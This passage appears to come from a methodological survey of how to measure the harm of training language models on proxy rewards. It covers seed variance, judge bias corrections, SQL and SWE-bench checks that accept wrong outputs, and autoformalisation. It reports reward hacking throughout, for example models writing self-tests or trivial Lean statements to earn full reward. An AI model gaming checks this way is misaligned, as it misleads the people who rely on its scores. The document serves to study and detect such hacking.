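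If 30% of seeds lead to hacking, there is a 17% chance that none of five runs hacks, in which case the proxy looks harmless. If only 10% of seeds do, the chance rises to 59%, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. When none of five runs hacks, the true share of hacking seeds could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A t-based interval calculated from five scores near 80 would be narrow and would not reflect this possibility. Where tampering can either take over or stay near zero, as in Countdown-Code, the share of runs that hack is itself a result.

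Jose and Stastny analyzed runs that learned to hack separately from runs that never did. In the runs that learned, the hacking rate reached nearly 100% and misalignment scores rose as hacking spread, while the other runs showed no such rise. Averaging all the runs would have suggested a moderate effect in each one.

Separate averages for hacking and non-hacking runs measure something different from the overall gap. Comparing only the hacking runs shows how models behave once they hack, but not whether one reward leads to hacking in more seeds than another. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since the researchers did not choose which runs would hack. Reporting the share of runs that hack, the average score in each group and the overall mean covers both the behavior within each group and the overall gap.

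### When hacking begins

Even if every run eventually hacks, the timing can vary. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack. If a run never reaches this level, its final step is used as the onset. The study covers 325 runs on LeetCode programming problems, using two Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing a function that tested its own solution. In 20 runs, it could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt.

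The researchers trained the larger model ten times with each of eight training recipes. They repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The prediction missed by 23.5% on average. For one recipe with a low learning rate, the error was zero, probably because no run reached the threshold and all were assigned the same final step as their onset. The average error for the other seven recipes was 27%, with a range from 9% when the model saw easy problems first to 45% when the problems most prone to hacking came last.

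Both groups of five contribute to this error, so if they err independently and by similar amounts, one group's median would typically be about 19% from the recipe's true median. Across recipes, the rank correlation between the two groups' medians was 0.67, so a researcher with five runs per recipe could easily misjudge which of two similar recipes hacks sooner.

The researchers' own predictor, a simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, did better. It tracks the probability of correct, hacking and other outputs for each problem. Its average error was 11.3%, and its predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. It did better partly because it can simulate 100 runs per recipe, which removes most of the sampling noise from the prediction. It needs runs on the same pool of problems, so it cannot predict hacking in an environment where nobody has trained a model.

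Runs with different seeds start hacking at different steps, which affects any gap measured at a fixed step. If hacking typically takes over near step 200, an evaluation at that step measures some runs before the change and others after it. The variance between runs may then be large at step 200 and much smaller 100 steps earlier or later. Plotting each run's scores separately over several steps shows this, whereas averaging the runs makes abrupt changes at different times look like one gradual decline.

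### Random rewards as a control

A third arm, trained on rewards that carry no information about correctness, can show how much of a model's change comes from the training procedure itself. If a coin toss decides each reward, the reward doesn't depend on the output's content, so the expected update in the simplest policy gradient method is zero because updates towards different outputs cancel on average. Within a single run, however, some outputs are rewarded more often than others by chance, so the updates don't cancel.

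Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math models in this way. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the policy gradient closely. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it on one seed and lowered it on another. Oertell and colleagues attribute the changes to shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, such as dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards and clipping, which limits how far one batch can move an output's probability.

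Two seeds gave opposite results, so single runs are unreliable. Unbiased noise could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that GRPO has a systematic bias. Better evidence for a bias comes from a much simpler test with two equally good choices, in which GRPO tended to favour whichever choice was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

Mao and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the starting model. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems. The version from the end of the first stage of original training scored 2.5%. Random rewards raised its score by 4.3 points on average, and correct rewards by 79.5. A version from shortly into the next stage started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must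 have averaged between about 8% and 17%, roughly where the model had started.

The mean gain of 26.8 points is thus another average of two very different outcomes, so its standard error is about 11 points. Across twelve versions from the second stage, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Seed noise may account for part of that range.

Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and trained the model on random rewards with 32 seeds. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no evaluation in any run was above 23%. The gains therefore seem to depend on the model practising a kind of task it can already partly do. However, 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and the best score tends to rise with the number of runs even if the average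 stays the same.

If both arms have enough runs, comparing the proxy arm with a random-reward arm gives a better estimate of what the proxy contributed than comparing it with the untrained model. An arm trained on the criterion is still necessary.

### What a report of a gap should contain

A table of every run's score and seed, in both arms, is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can use it to calculate the standard deviation, run a permutation test and see whether a few unusual runs produced the gap. It should include runs that crashed or collapsed, with the reason for any exclusion. The report should also state what the seed changed, whether the arms shared seeds, how many questions each model was asked, and how many answers it gave.

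Researchers should report the mean gap with a confidence interval calculated over runs. To show that a proxy is harmless, they should also set the largest acceptable loss in advance, as Zhang did for the leaky test suites, and compare the interval with that limit.

Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance. If they add seeds only when the first results are inconclusive, and stop once they reach significance, they will find too many false gaps. If they do add seeds later, publishing the original and added runs separately lets readers check whether the gap also appears in the added runs.

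Researchers also need a rule for choosing which checkpoint to evaluate. Taking each run's best checkpoint hides any late decline that would show up if every run were evaluated at the same step. Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions also inflates the result, because some of that score is luck, so researchers need a separate set of questions for the choice.

An average gap of 10 points could mean that every proxy-trained model is 10 points worse, or that one in seven is 70 points worse and the rest are unaffected. Where hacking is possible, the report should therefore give the number of runs in which it occurred, the definition used to count them, and the step at which each of those runs crossed the threshold.

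## From a gap on the criterion to a claim about semantic correctness

With enough seeds, an experiment can show that training on the proxy lowers the score on the evaluation criterion. But the criterion is also sometimes wrong, so the gap in semantic correctness may be larger or smaller than the measured gap, or have the opposite sign.

### Equal errors shrink the gap

For one model, let s be the share of outputs that are right in meaning, a the share of its wrong outputs that the criterion accepts, and b the share of its right outputs that the criterion rejects. Then

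criterion score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + (1 − a − b)s

If a and b are the same in both arms, subtracting one score from the other leaves

performance gap = (1 − a − b) × semantic gap

where the semantic gap is the difference between the two models' values of s. As a constructed example, take a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, with one model right 90% of the time and the other 70%. They score 77% and 61%, so a 16-point gap on the criterion means 20 points in meaning. As long as a + b is below 1, the measured gap has the right sign and can only understate the loss.

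### Unequal errors can create a gap or hide one

A model trained on the criterion can learn its conventions, such as which of several good synonyms a dictionary happens to list. The criterion then rejects fewer of that model's right outputs. In a second constructed example, both models are right equally often and the criterion never accepts a wrong output:

| | Right in meaning (s) | Right outputs rejected (b) | Criterion score |
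|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-trained model | 85% | 2% | 83.3% |
| Proxy-trained model | 85% | 20% | 68.0% |

The criterion shows a gap of 15.3 points, although training on the proxy cost nothing in meaning. In general, with subscripts C and P for the criterion-trained and proxy-trained models,

performance gap = (1 − a_C − b_C)(s_C − s_P) + (a_C − a_P)(1 − s_P) + (b_P − b_C)s_P

The first term is the semantic gap, shrunk as before. The other two come entirely from differences in how the criterion treats the two models. Only the last term matters in the example, where it is 0.18 × 0.85 = 0.153.

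More seeds shrink the standard error but can't remove this bias, because every run in the criterion-trained arm learns from the same criterion and picks up much the same conventions. A hundred seeds would give a narrow interval near 15.3 points and a tiny p-value, even with a true loss of zero.

A gap of zero can also hide a difference in correctness. Suppose the criterion-trained model is right 80% of the time and the criterion judges all its outputs correctly. The proxy-trained model is right only 70% of the time, but the criterion accepts all its correct outputs and a third of its wrong ones. Both models then score 80%, so the gap is zero despite a 10-point loss in correctness. This could happen if the training check and the criterion miss the same errors, for example because both are test suites that omit the same unusual input.

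Unequal errors can also arise without any training on the criterion. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two off-the-shelf models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen when scored against the known answers, but 12.7 points less accurate when scored by a language-model judge, Mistral Large. The judge's Youden index was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were close to uninformative.

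### How unequal the errors would have to be

When nobody has measured a and b, it is still possible to work out what values would make a gap disappear. Chen and colleagues do this for their vocabulary experiment. Assume that every answer in WordNet's set is right in meaning. Let u be the share of the other answers that are right for the model trained on the model-written key, and v the same share for the model trained on WordNet's sets. With the averages over six seeds,

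semantic gap = (0.911 + 0.089v) − (0.726 + 0.274u)

| u | v | Semantic gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −5.3 |

Chen and colleagues write that the gap would reverse only if the first model's unlisted answers were almost all right and the second model's almost all wrong. The formula gives a weaker condition. If none of the second model's unlisted answers are right (v = 0), the gap reverses once more than 68% of the first model's are right (u > 0.68). If half of the second model's are right (v = 0.5), the threshold for u is 84%. A difference that large between the two models seems unlikely in practice, but it would not be surprising if the gap shrank by half.

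### A criterion that favours neither arm

One remedy is to score both models on a criterion that neither was trained on, such as a second dictionary. This removes the advantage of the model trained on the original criterion, but the new criterion may still make more errors on one model's outputs than on the other's. Chen and colleagues found such a difference in test suites written by Qwen2.5-14B. Suites that accepted a reference solution rejected 1.0% of correct programs by Qwen models and 6.4% of those by three other model families. All the programs had passed the same full set of tests, so the suites were apparently rejecting unfamiliar ways of writing correct code.

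Adding more judges helps less than it would if their judgments were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones, so a gap that all nine confirm may still come from a shared bias.

If the answer set is complete, a and b are zero and the performance gap equals the semantic gap. The number task of Chen and colleagues has a complete set. For other tasks, the set only needs to cover the answers that the two models give, so researchers can collect every distinct answer and have people judge each one once. This is practical for one-word answers, which recur often, but not for essays or programs, where almost every output is new.

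### A blind human audit

For longer outputs, people can judge a random sample from each arm. The raters should not know which model wrote an output or whether it passed the criterion, since either could bias them. The sample should include both outputs that passed and outputs that failed, or the audit will miss either the wrongly accepted outputs or the wrongly rejected ones.

The usual formula for a 95% interval gives the sample size:

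number of outputs = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / margin²

The product s(1 − s) is at most 0.25, so 385 outputs are enough to estimate any one proportion to within 5 points. If s is about 0.85, 196 are enough. A gap is the difference between two proportions, each with its own error, so with 385 outputs per arm its margin of error can be as large as about 7 points. Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes up to 769 outputs per arm.

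These numbers apply to independent outputs. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the sample should cover many questions and all the training runs. To support a claim about the rewards rather than about these particular models, the analysis must also account for variation between seeds.

Smaller audits can answer questions that need less precision. Chen and colleagues propose a blind re-check of 50 to 100 failures from their school-exercise system, where an automated grader attributed about ten times as many failures to missing answers as to wrong entries. That sample is large enough to test a ten-to-one ratio, but 100 outputs can leave a margin of error of 10 percentage points on a proportion.

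An audit can also focus on the uncertain outputs. In the vocabulary experiment, an auditor who assumes that WordNet's listed answers are right needs to check only the unlisted ones, which make up 27% of one arm's answers and 9% of the other's. Checking 200 unlisted answers from each arm would give a margin of error of about 2 points at most on the semantic gap, before allowing for variation between seeds. This looks like an easy way to resolve the largest doubt about that experiment.

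Raters also make mistakes, and the same algebra applies to their errors. Blinding makes those errors less likely to differ by arm, although differences in length or style could still influence the raters.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and they gave the adjustment. In the notation used here, it is the formula for the criterion score solved for s:

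s = (criterion score − a) / (1 − a − b)

The error rates usually come from a calibration set, a sample whose correct verdicts are known. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from a health study in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. With a = 0.031 and b = 0.059, the corrected estimate is 2.4%.

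The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula shows why. If q is the criterion score over n outputs, and the calibration set has m right and r wrong outputs, then

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + b(1 − b)s²/m + a(1 − a)(1 − s)²/r] / (1 − a − b)²

In the HIV example, the calibration set included only 32 uninfected people (r = 32), and this small sample accounts for about four fifths of the variance. Testing thousands more participants would hardly have helped, just as scoring more outputs doesn't help when the criterion's error rates are uncertain.

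The correction fails if 1 − a − b is zero, because the test result is then unrelated to whether a person is ill. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also assumes better-than-chance accuracy, but Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula works for a worse-than-chance test too, provided the error rates are correct. They also set a more demanding condition, that the error rates are the same in the study as in the calibration set. An estimate below 0 or above 1 is a sign that the rates may differ.

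Several recent papers apply the correction to language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to shorten it by choosing which calibration examples to label. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. A language model classified 65,704 pairs, and the paper estimated the model's error rates from 164 pairs with known labels. The paper states its assumption that these error rates are constant across all the pairs.

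*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers had confirmed 23. With a score of zero, the corrected estimate is zero or negative whatever the error rates are, so the formula can't recover the missed defects.

### Error rates for each arm

Comparing two arms requires separate error rates for each. In the second constructed example, correcting each arm with its own rates gives 0.833/0.98 and 0.680/0.80, which are both 85%, so the false gap disappears. Applying the average b of 0.11 to both arms instead gives 93.6% and 76.4%. The false gap grows from 15.3 points to 17.2 because the shared correction divides the whole measured gap, including the bias, by 0.89.

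The effect was much larger in Fiedler's biology comparison, where the true difference was +4.8 points. Correcting both models with one calibration set moved the estimated difference from −12.7 points to −33.0, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave −0.2, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because dividing by an index near zero magnifies the uncertainty.

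Finding no significant difference between the two sets of error rates does not justify a shared correction either. On mathematics questions, the true difference in accuracy between the same two models was only 0.3 points. The interval for the difference in the judge's Youden index included zero, but the shared correction gave an accuracy difference of −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. This was further from the true value than the uncorrected estimate of −4.6.

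### Prediction-powered inference

An audit of each arm already gives an unbiased estimate of s, but it ignores the thousands of outputs that only the criterion has scored. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their method was designed for scientists with many machine-learning predictions and few measurements. Here, the criterion's verdicts are the predictions and the human verdicts are the measurements:

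estimate of s = mean criterion score of the unaudited outputs − mean of (criterion verdict − human verdict) in the audit

The second term measures the criterion's bias on this model and removes it. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (criterion − human)/n + variance of criterion/N)

for n audited and N unaudited outputs. Since N is usually large, the width depends mostly on how often the criterion and the raters disagree.

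The method makes no assumption about the criterion's accuracy, but it does assume that the audited and unaudited outputs come from the same distribution, which random sampling ensures, and that the criterion is independent of the data. Training a model on the criterion doesn't violate the second assumption, as long as the criterion was fixed before the evaluation. But if researchers adjust a judge's prompt until it agrees with the audit, the audit will understate the judge's errors on the unaudited outputs.

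A poor criterion can make the interval wider than human verdicts alone would. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version of the method that multiplies the criterion's verdicts by a weight λ in both terms. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human verdicts, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen one guarantees that its variance is no higher than it would be with the human verdicts alone.

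The second constructed example shows the difference. With 385 audited outputs per arm and a very large number of unaudited ones, the margins in points are:

| Method | Criterion-trained model | Proxy-trained model | Semantic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | ±3.6 | ±3.6 | ±5.0 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±1.3 | ±3.8 | ±4.0 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±1.2 | ±2.8 | ±3.1 |

All three methods give estimates centred on the true gap of zero rather than on 15.3. The criterion's verdicts help most for the model whose outputs it judges accurately. For the proxy-trained model, the original method is slightly worse than the audit alone, and the best weight is about 0.47.

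In Fiedler's biology comparison, only the weighted method got the direction right, but it overestimated the difference. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated +14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true +4.8. Fiedler attributes this to the judge's poor quality, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the method gives an uninformative judge almost no weight and relies on the known answers instead. The calibration questions may have been unrepresentative by chance. Estimates with a second judge and with a larger calibration budget were similarly too high, but they are weak evidence of a flaw in the method if they used much of the same calibration data.

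## Outputs that pass the check but are wrong

A score gap appears only when the training check and the evaluation criterion disagree. Many projects use nearly the same check for both, so a wrong output that earns the reward also counts as a success in the evaluation. Finding these outputs requires a stricter check. Researchers have built such checks for database queries and program repair. Similar hidden errors occur in formal mathematics and written reasoning.

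### Database queries that match by coincidence

A text-to-SQL model takes a question in ordinary language and a description of a database, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The usual reward, called execution match, is 1 if the model's query and a reference query return the same results on an example database, and 0 if they don't. BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, uses the same rule for evaluation.

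*Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contrasts execution match with semantic equivalence, which requires two queries to return the same result on every possible database with the same structure. No procedure can decide semantic equivalence for all pairs of queries, so developers compare the queries' results on one database instead. If a question asks for employees who earn more than 50,000, and everyone in that database does, a query that leaves out the salary condition still passes. Two unrelated queries also match if both return nothing. Execution match can also reject correct queries, for example because they list the columns in a different order.

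Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, give an example from training. The reference query averages a customer's order totals, while the model's query averages the prices of individual items. The two agree whenever each order contains a single item. With invented prices:

| Database | Average order total (reference) | Average item price (model) |
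|---|---|---|
| Two orders of one item each, priced 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 |
| One order of two items, priced 10 and 20 | 30 | 15 |

To measure how often this happens, Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL, a program that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. They limited the search to 30 seconds per pair and two rows per table, which is enough to find the second database above. They ran it on rewarded queries during 300 training steps of Kimi-K2.6, a large open model. VeriEQL found such a database for 28.8% to 38.4% of these queries, with an average of 32.8%, and the share did not fall as the model improved.

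Zhu and Choi call this a false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted queries that are wrong, not the FPR defined earlier. The figure could be too low, because VeriEQL misses pairs that differ only on larger databases, and a query counts as acceptable if VeriEQL ran out of time or could not handle some part of it. It could also be too high, because VeriEQL may refute a query using a database that would never occur in practice. Zeng and colleagues call two queries weakly equivalent if they will most likely give the same results on the data people actually use, and some of the refuted third may meet that standard. VeriEQL also compares the model's query with the reference query, not with the question, so if the question is ambiguous, a refuted query may be a reasonable answer to it.

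### Reference queries that are wrong

The reference query may itself be wrong. One BIRD question asks how many of the users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male, but the reference query uses a threshold of 10 likes and counts a user once for every tweet above it. A model trained on this example gets no reward for a correct query unless its result happens to match the reference result, and an evaluation that uses the same reference repeats the error.

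Zhu and Choi had SQL experts check about 2,500 BIRD training examples, and at least two people worked on each. The experts corrected 52% of the reference queries, 26% of the questions and 18% of the background notes, and 61% of the examples had at least one error. When a language model reviewed the same examples, 90.6% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only 24.5% of all errors. About 16% of the experts' first corrections failed a second expert's review.

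The researchers then trained Kimi-K2.6 on the original and the corrected data. They evaluated the results on two expert-corrected versions of a 498-question BIRD set. In one version, experts had corrected only the reference queries. In the other, they had also corrected the questions and notes. The published differences between conditions imply these scores:

| Training | Only references corrected | Everything corrected |
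|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Original data, adjusted reward | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| Corrected data, execution match | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Corrected data, adjusted reward | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Training on the original, uncorrected data made the model worse than no training, even though that dataset is 3.8 times as large as the corrected one. This is partly because the model learned the annotators' mistakes. For example, a model trained on the uncorrected data correctly used DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

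The experts also rewrote questions and notes, so the two datasets differ in more than their reference queries. Still, the corrected data also helped another model, and it helped on a benchmark other than BIRD. Zhu and Choi trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on each dataset with plain execution match. The corrected data gave scores 11.0 to 16.1 points higher on the two BIRD sets, and 11.8 and 14.0 points higher on two versions of Spider2.

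The adjusted reward penalises coincidental matches by giving 0.8 instead of 1 to a query that matches the reference result but that VeriEQL refutes. It also subtracts 0.1 each time the model breaks a rule requiring it to explain how it used the background notes. Together these changes added 2.8 and 3.8 points, or about 14 and 19 questions. Zhu and Choi calculated their confidence intervals over test questions, so variation between training runs could account for some of the difference. Both changes were made at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalising coincidental matches.

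The penalty is mild. Suppose a group of 16 queries contains eight that fail, four that match but are refuted by VeriEQL, and four that pass both checks. The mean reward is 0.45, so GRPO's formula gives the refuted queries an advantage of about +0.77 and those that pass both checks about +1.21, and training still reinforces both. If VeriEQL refutes every matching query in the group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. Zhu and Choi chose a partial penalty because VeriEQL itself can fail.

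The final model's score of 93.8% is statistically indistinguishable from a human score of 92.96%, and the paper describes this as human-level accuracy. But the human score comes from a different set of BIRD questions. The model's score also comes from execution match on one example database per question, so it can be inflated by the same coincidental matches that inflated the training reward.

### One evaluation shows no loss and another does

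A stricter comparison of results can reveal damage that the usual evaluation misses. In *DualSQL*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in how the reward compared their results with the reference results. The first used BIRD's ordinary execution match, which compares results as sets, ignoring duplicates and row order. If the correct result is "Paris, Rome", a query that returns "Rome, Paris, Paris" passes.

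The second used a new measure, robust execution match. It counts duplicates, allows columns in any order, and checks the order of rows if the reference query sorts them.

| Reward used in training | Score on ordinary match | Score on robust match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary match | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| Robust match | 69.6% | 66.7% |

The model trained on robust match outscores the model trained on ordinary match by 3.0 points when both are evaluated on robust match, but by only 0.4 points when they are evaluated on ordinary match. A developer who used ordinary match for both training and evaluation would therefore see almost no gap. Chen, Gan and colleagues found that the model trained on ordinary match struggled with questions that require sorting or removing duplicates, and its reward ignored errors in both.

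The second model had an advantage because it was trained on the rule that revealed the gap. This matters less than in the vocabulary experiment, because a repeated row or a wrong order is often a real mistake. A more serious limitation is that the published spread, about 0.3 points for the second model, seems to come from repeated evaluations rather than separate training runs.

Robust match is more lenient than ordinary match in some respects. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% under ordinary match and 81.4% under robust match on another benchmark, Spider. This is probably because ordinary match rejected queries that listed the right columns in a different order. Both measures use a single example database, so the query that averaged item prices would pass either one.

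### Errors that never change the result

Some errors have no effect on the reward. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a query that counts female students but also uses a table of courses it doesn't need. If the count is the same, execution match gives this query the same reward as a simpler one. The extra table makes the query slower and more likely to break if somebody reorganises the database.

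They define a reward's sensitivity to an error as

sensitivity = |mean reward of outputs with the error − mean reward of outputs without it|

A check's sensitivity to an error equals the absolute value of the Youden index if the error is simply being wrong. Sensitivity can also be defined for narrower errors, so a check can have a high Youden index overall and still have zero sensitivity to one kind of mistake. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues prove that when sensitivity is zero, outputs with the error get the same average advantage as outputs without it. Training then does not systematically remove the error, although the error may still become more or less common if it tends to occur with something that does affect the reward.

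In a simulation of GRPO, 20% of SQL queries initially contained an unnecessary or faulty join, an operation that combines tables. When these errors never changed the result, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps, while errors in filtering conditions, which usually did change the result, fell from 30% to 0.4%. When three in ten join errors changed the result, the join error rate fell to 5.4% within 500 steps. Adding detectors for each type of error to the reward lowered the rate to 2.1%, or to 3.3% when the detectors made frequent mistakes.

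These results illustrate the theorem but provide little evidence about real models. The simulated policy consists of two error probabilities, which training can adjust separately. Learning to write better filters might also change how a language model joins tables. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues did not test any trained language models, and the real error frequencies they analyse come from systems that use prompting rather than reinforcement learning.

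### Software fixes that pass too few tests

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can repair software. Each task gives the system a real issue reported in an open-source Python project, along with the project's code. The system writes a patch, and the benchmark runs tests on it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests fail before the repair and must pass afterwards, while others already pass and must keep passing. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for quality.

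SWE-bench can pass incorrect patches because it runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue themselves. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's test files on the 877 passing patches from three systems. On average, 7.8% of the patches broke something that the developers already had a test for.

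To look for errors that the developers' tests also miss, the researchers had a language model write tests that pass with either the system's patch or the developers' patch, but not both. They found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the test for imaginary numbers. The AI-written patch skipped that test in that mode, so SymPy accepted imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. The benchmark's tests did not include an imaginary point.

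A patch that behaves differently from the developers' patch is not always wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51, often because the issue did not say what the program should do. Combined with the patches that failed the full developer tests, this gives an estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. That figure counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, and counting all of them as wrong would raise it to about 31%.

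In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to strengthen the tests. The model first wrote tests for code that the repair affects but the existing tests do not run. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

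For example, an issue in Django, a framework for building websites, asked developers to change how it passes a database password to another program, using a method that accepts only text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI-written patches don't, and they passed because the original tests used only text passwords. They fail when the password is a number. Yu and colleagues count this as an error, which is reasonable if Django is supposed to accept numeric passwords, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

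Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in the new tests, which for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Leaving out the new tests for those tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false negative rate of 10.6%, but that is the share of tasks affected. Nobody has measured what share of correct patches the final tests reject.

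The number of wrong patches found also depends on how thoroughly researchers test the patches. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, or about 1%. When Yu and colleagues repeated their method on 50 tasks with a different language model writing the tests, the average drop in score was 15.9 points instead of 19.4.

Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, and the leading system scored 45.9% on it. The strengthened tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

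Yu and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and classed 47 as faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes. They suggest that training on rewards for passing tests encourages these shallow solutions. Their data can't confirm this, because they compared finished systems and trained none themselves. In Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites, training on the weaker tests did no measurable harm.

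### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably much lower among the remaining tasks, because models failed them less often.

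When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it noted that tests in the original benchmark were often too specific or even unrelated to the issue. The human screening for the new version evidently did not remove all tasks with such tests.

These errors and the ones Yu and colleagues found can cancel out in the total score. The strengthened tests removed 16.6 points from the leading system's score. If that system had also written correct patches for all 82 tasks with overly strict tests, and lost credit for every one, its true score would be 62.2 + 16.4, or 78.6%. That is close to its official score of 78.8%, although about a third of the verdicts would be wrong. The real number of correct patches rejected this way is unknown and surely smaller, but a plausible total score is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

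OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the broken tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full benchmark that classed 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable, some because the tests require the exact class names the original developers chose.

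These percentages measure how many tasks are faulty, while those from Wang, Pradel and Liu and from Yu and colleagues measure how many passing patches are wrong, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. A faulty task may also have both problems. For example, its tests might require a particular class name and still accept a patch that uses the name but handles the data incorrectly.

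If developers used such tasks for training, a model would learn nothing from a test that no ordinary patch could pass, unless it had memorised the original developers' code, in which case the test would reward memorisation.

### Formal statements that compile but mean something else

Mathematicians use programs such as Lean to check proofs. They must first write the theorem in Lean's formal language, and researchers train language models to do this translation, known as autoformalisation. Lean can check whether a statement compiles, meaning that its grammar is valid and its parts fit together, but not whether it matches the original theorem.

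| Original theorem | Formal version, in words | Compiles? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all integers a and b, (a − b) + b = a | The same formula for natural numbers | Yes | No |
| There are infinitely many primes | Some number has a prime larger than it | Yes | No |
| Any theorem | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes | No |

The first version is false, though it looks right, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. With a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is 0 + 5, which is 5 rather than 3. The second is true but trivial, since 3 is a prime larger than 2. Requiring a proof would rule out the first mistake but not the other two. It would also allow a statement whose assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

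The compile rate is therefore only an upper limit on the share of faithful translations, and ranking models by it can give the wrong order. If 95% of one model's statements compile and 50% are faithful, while 80% of another's compile and 70% are faithful, the first model ranks higher even though it translates less faithfully.

*FormaRL* (2025) trains a translator with a reward that combines two checks. The translated statement must compile, and a language model must judge that it means the same as the original. Removing either check ruined the training.

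The table suggests why the compile check isn't enough by itself. A model can earn the reward every time by writing "1 + 1 = 2" for each theorem, much as it could by writing the word "python" in the arithmetic experiment. If the language-model judge is used alone, the model has no incentive to write valid Lean, because the judge can accept a statement that resembles the theorem but doesn't compile.

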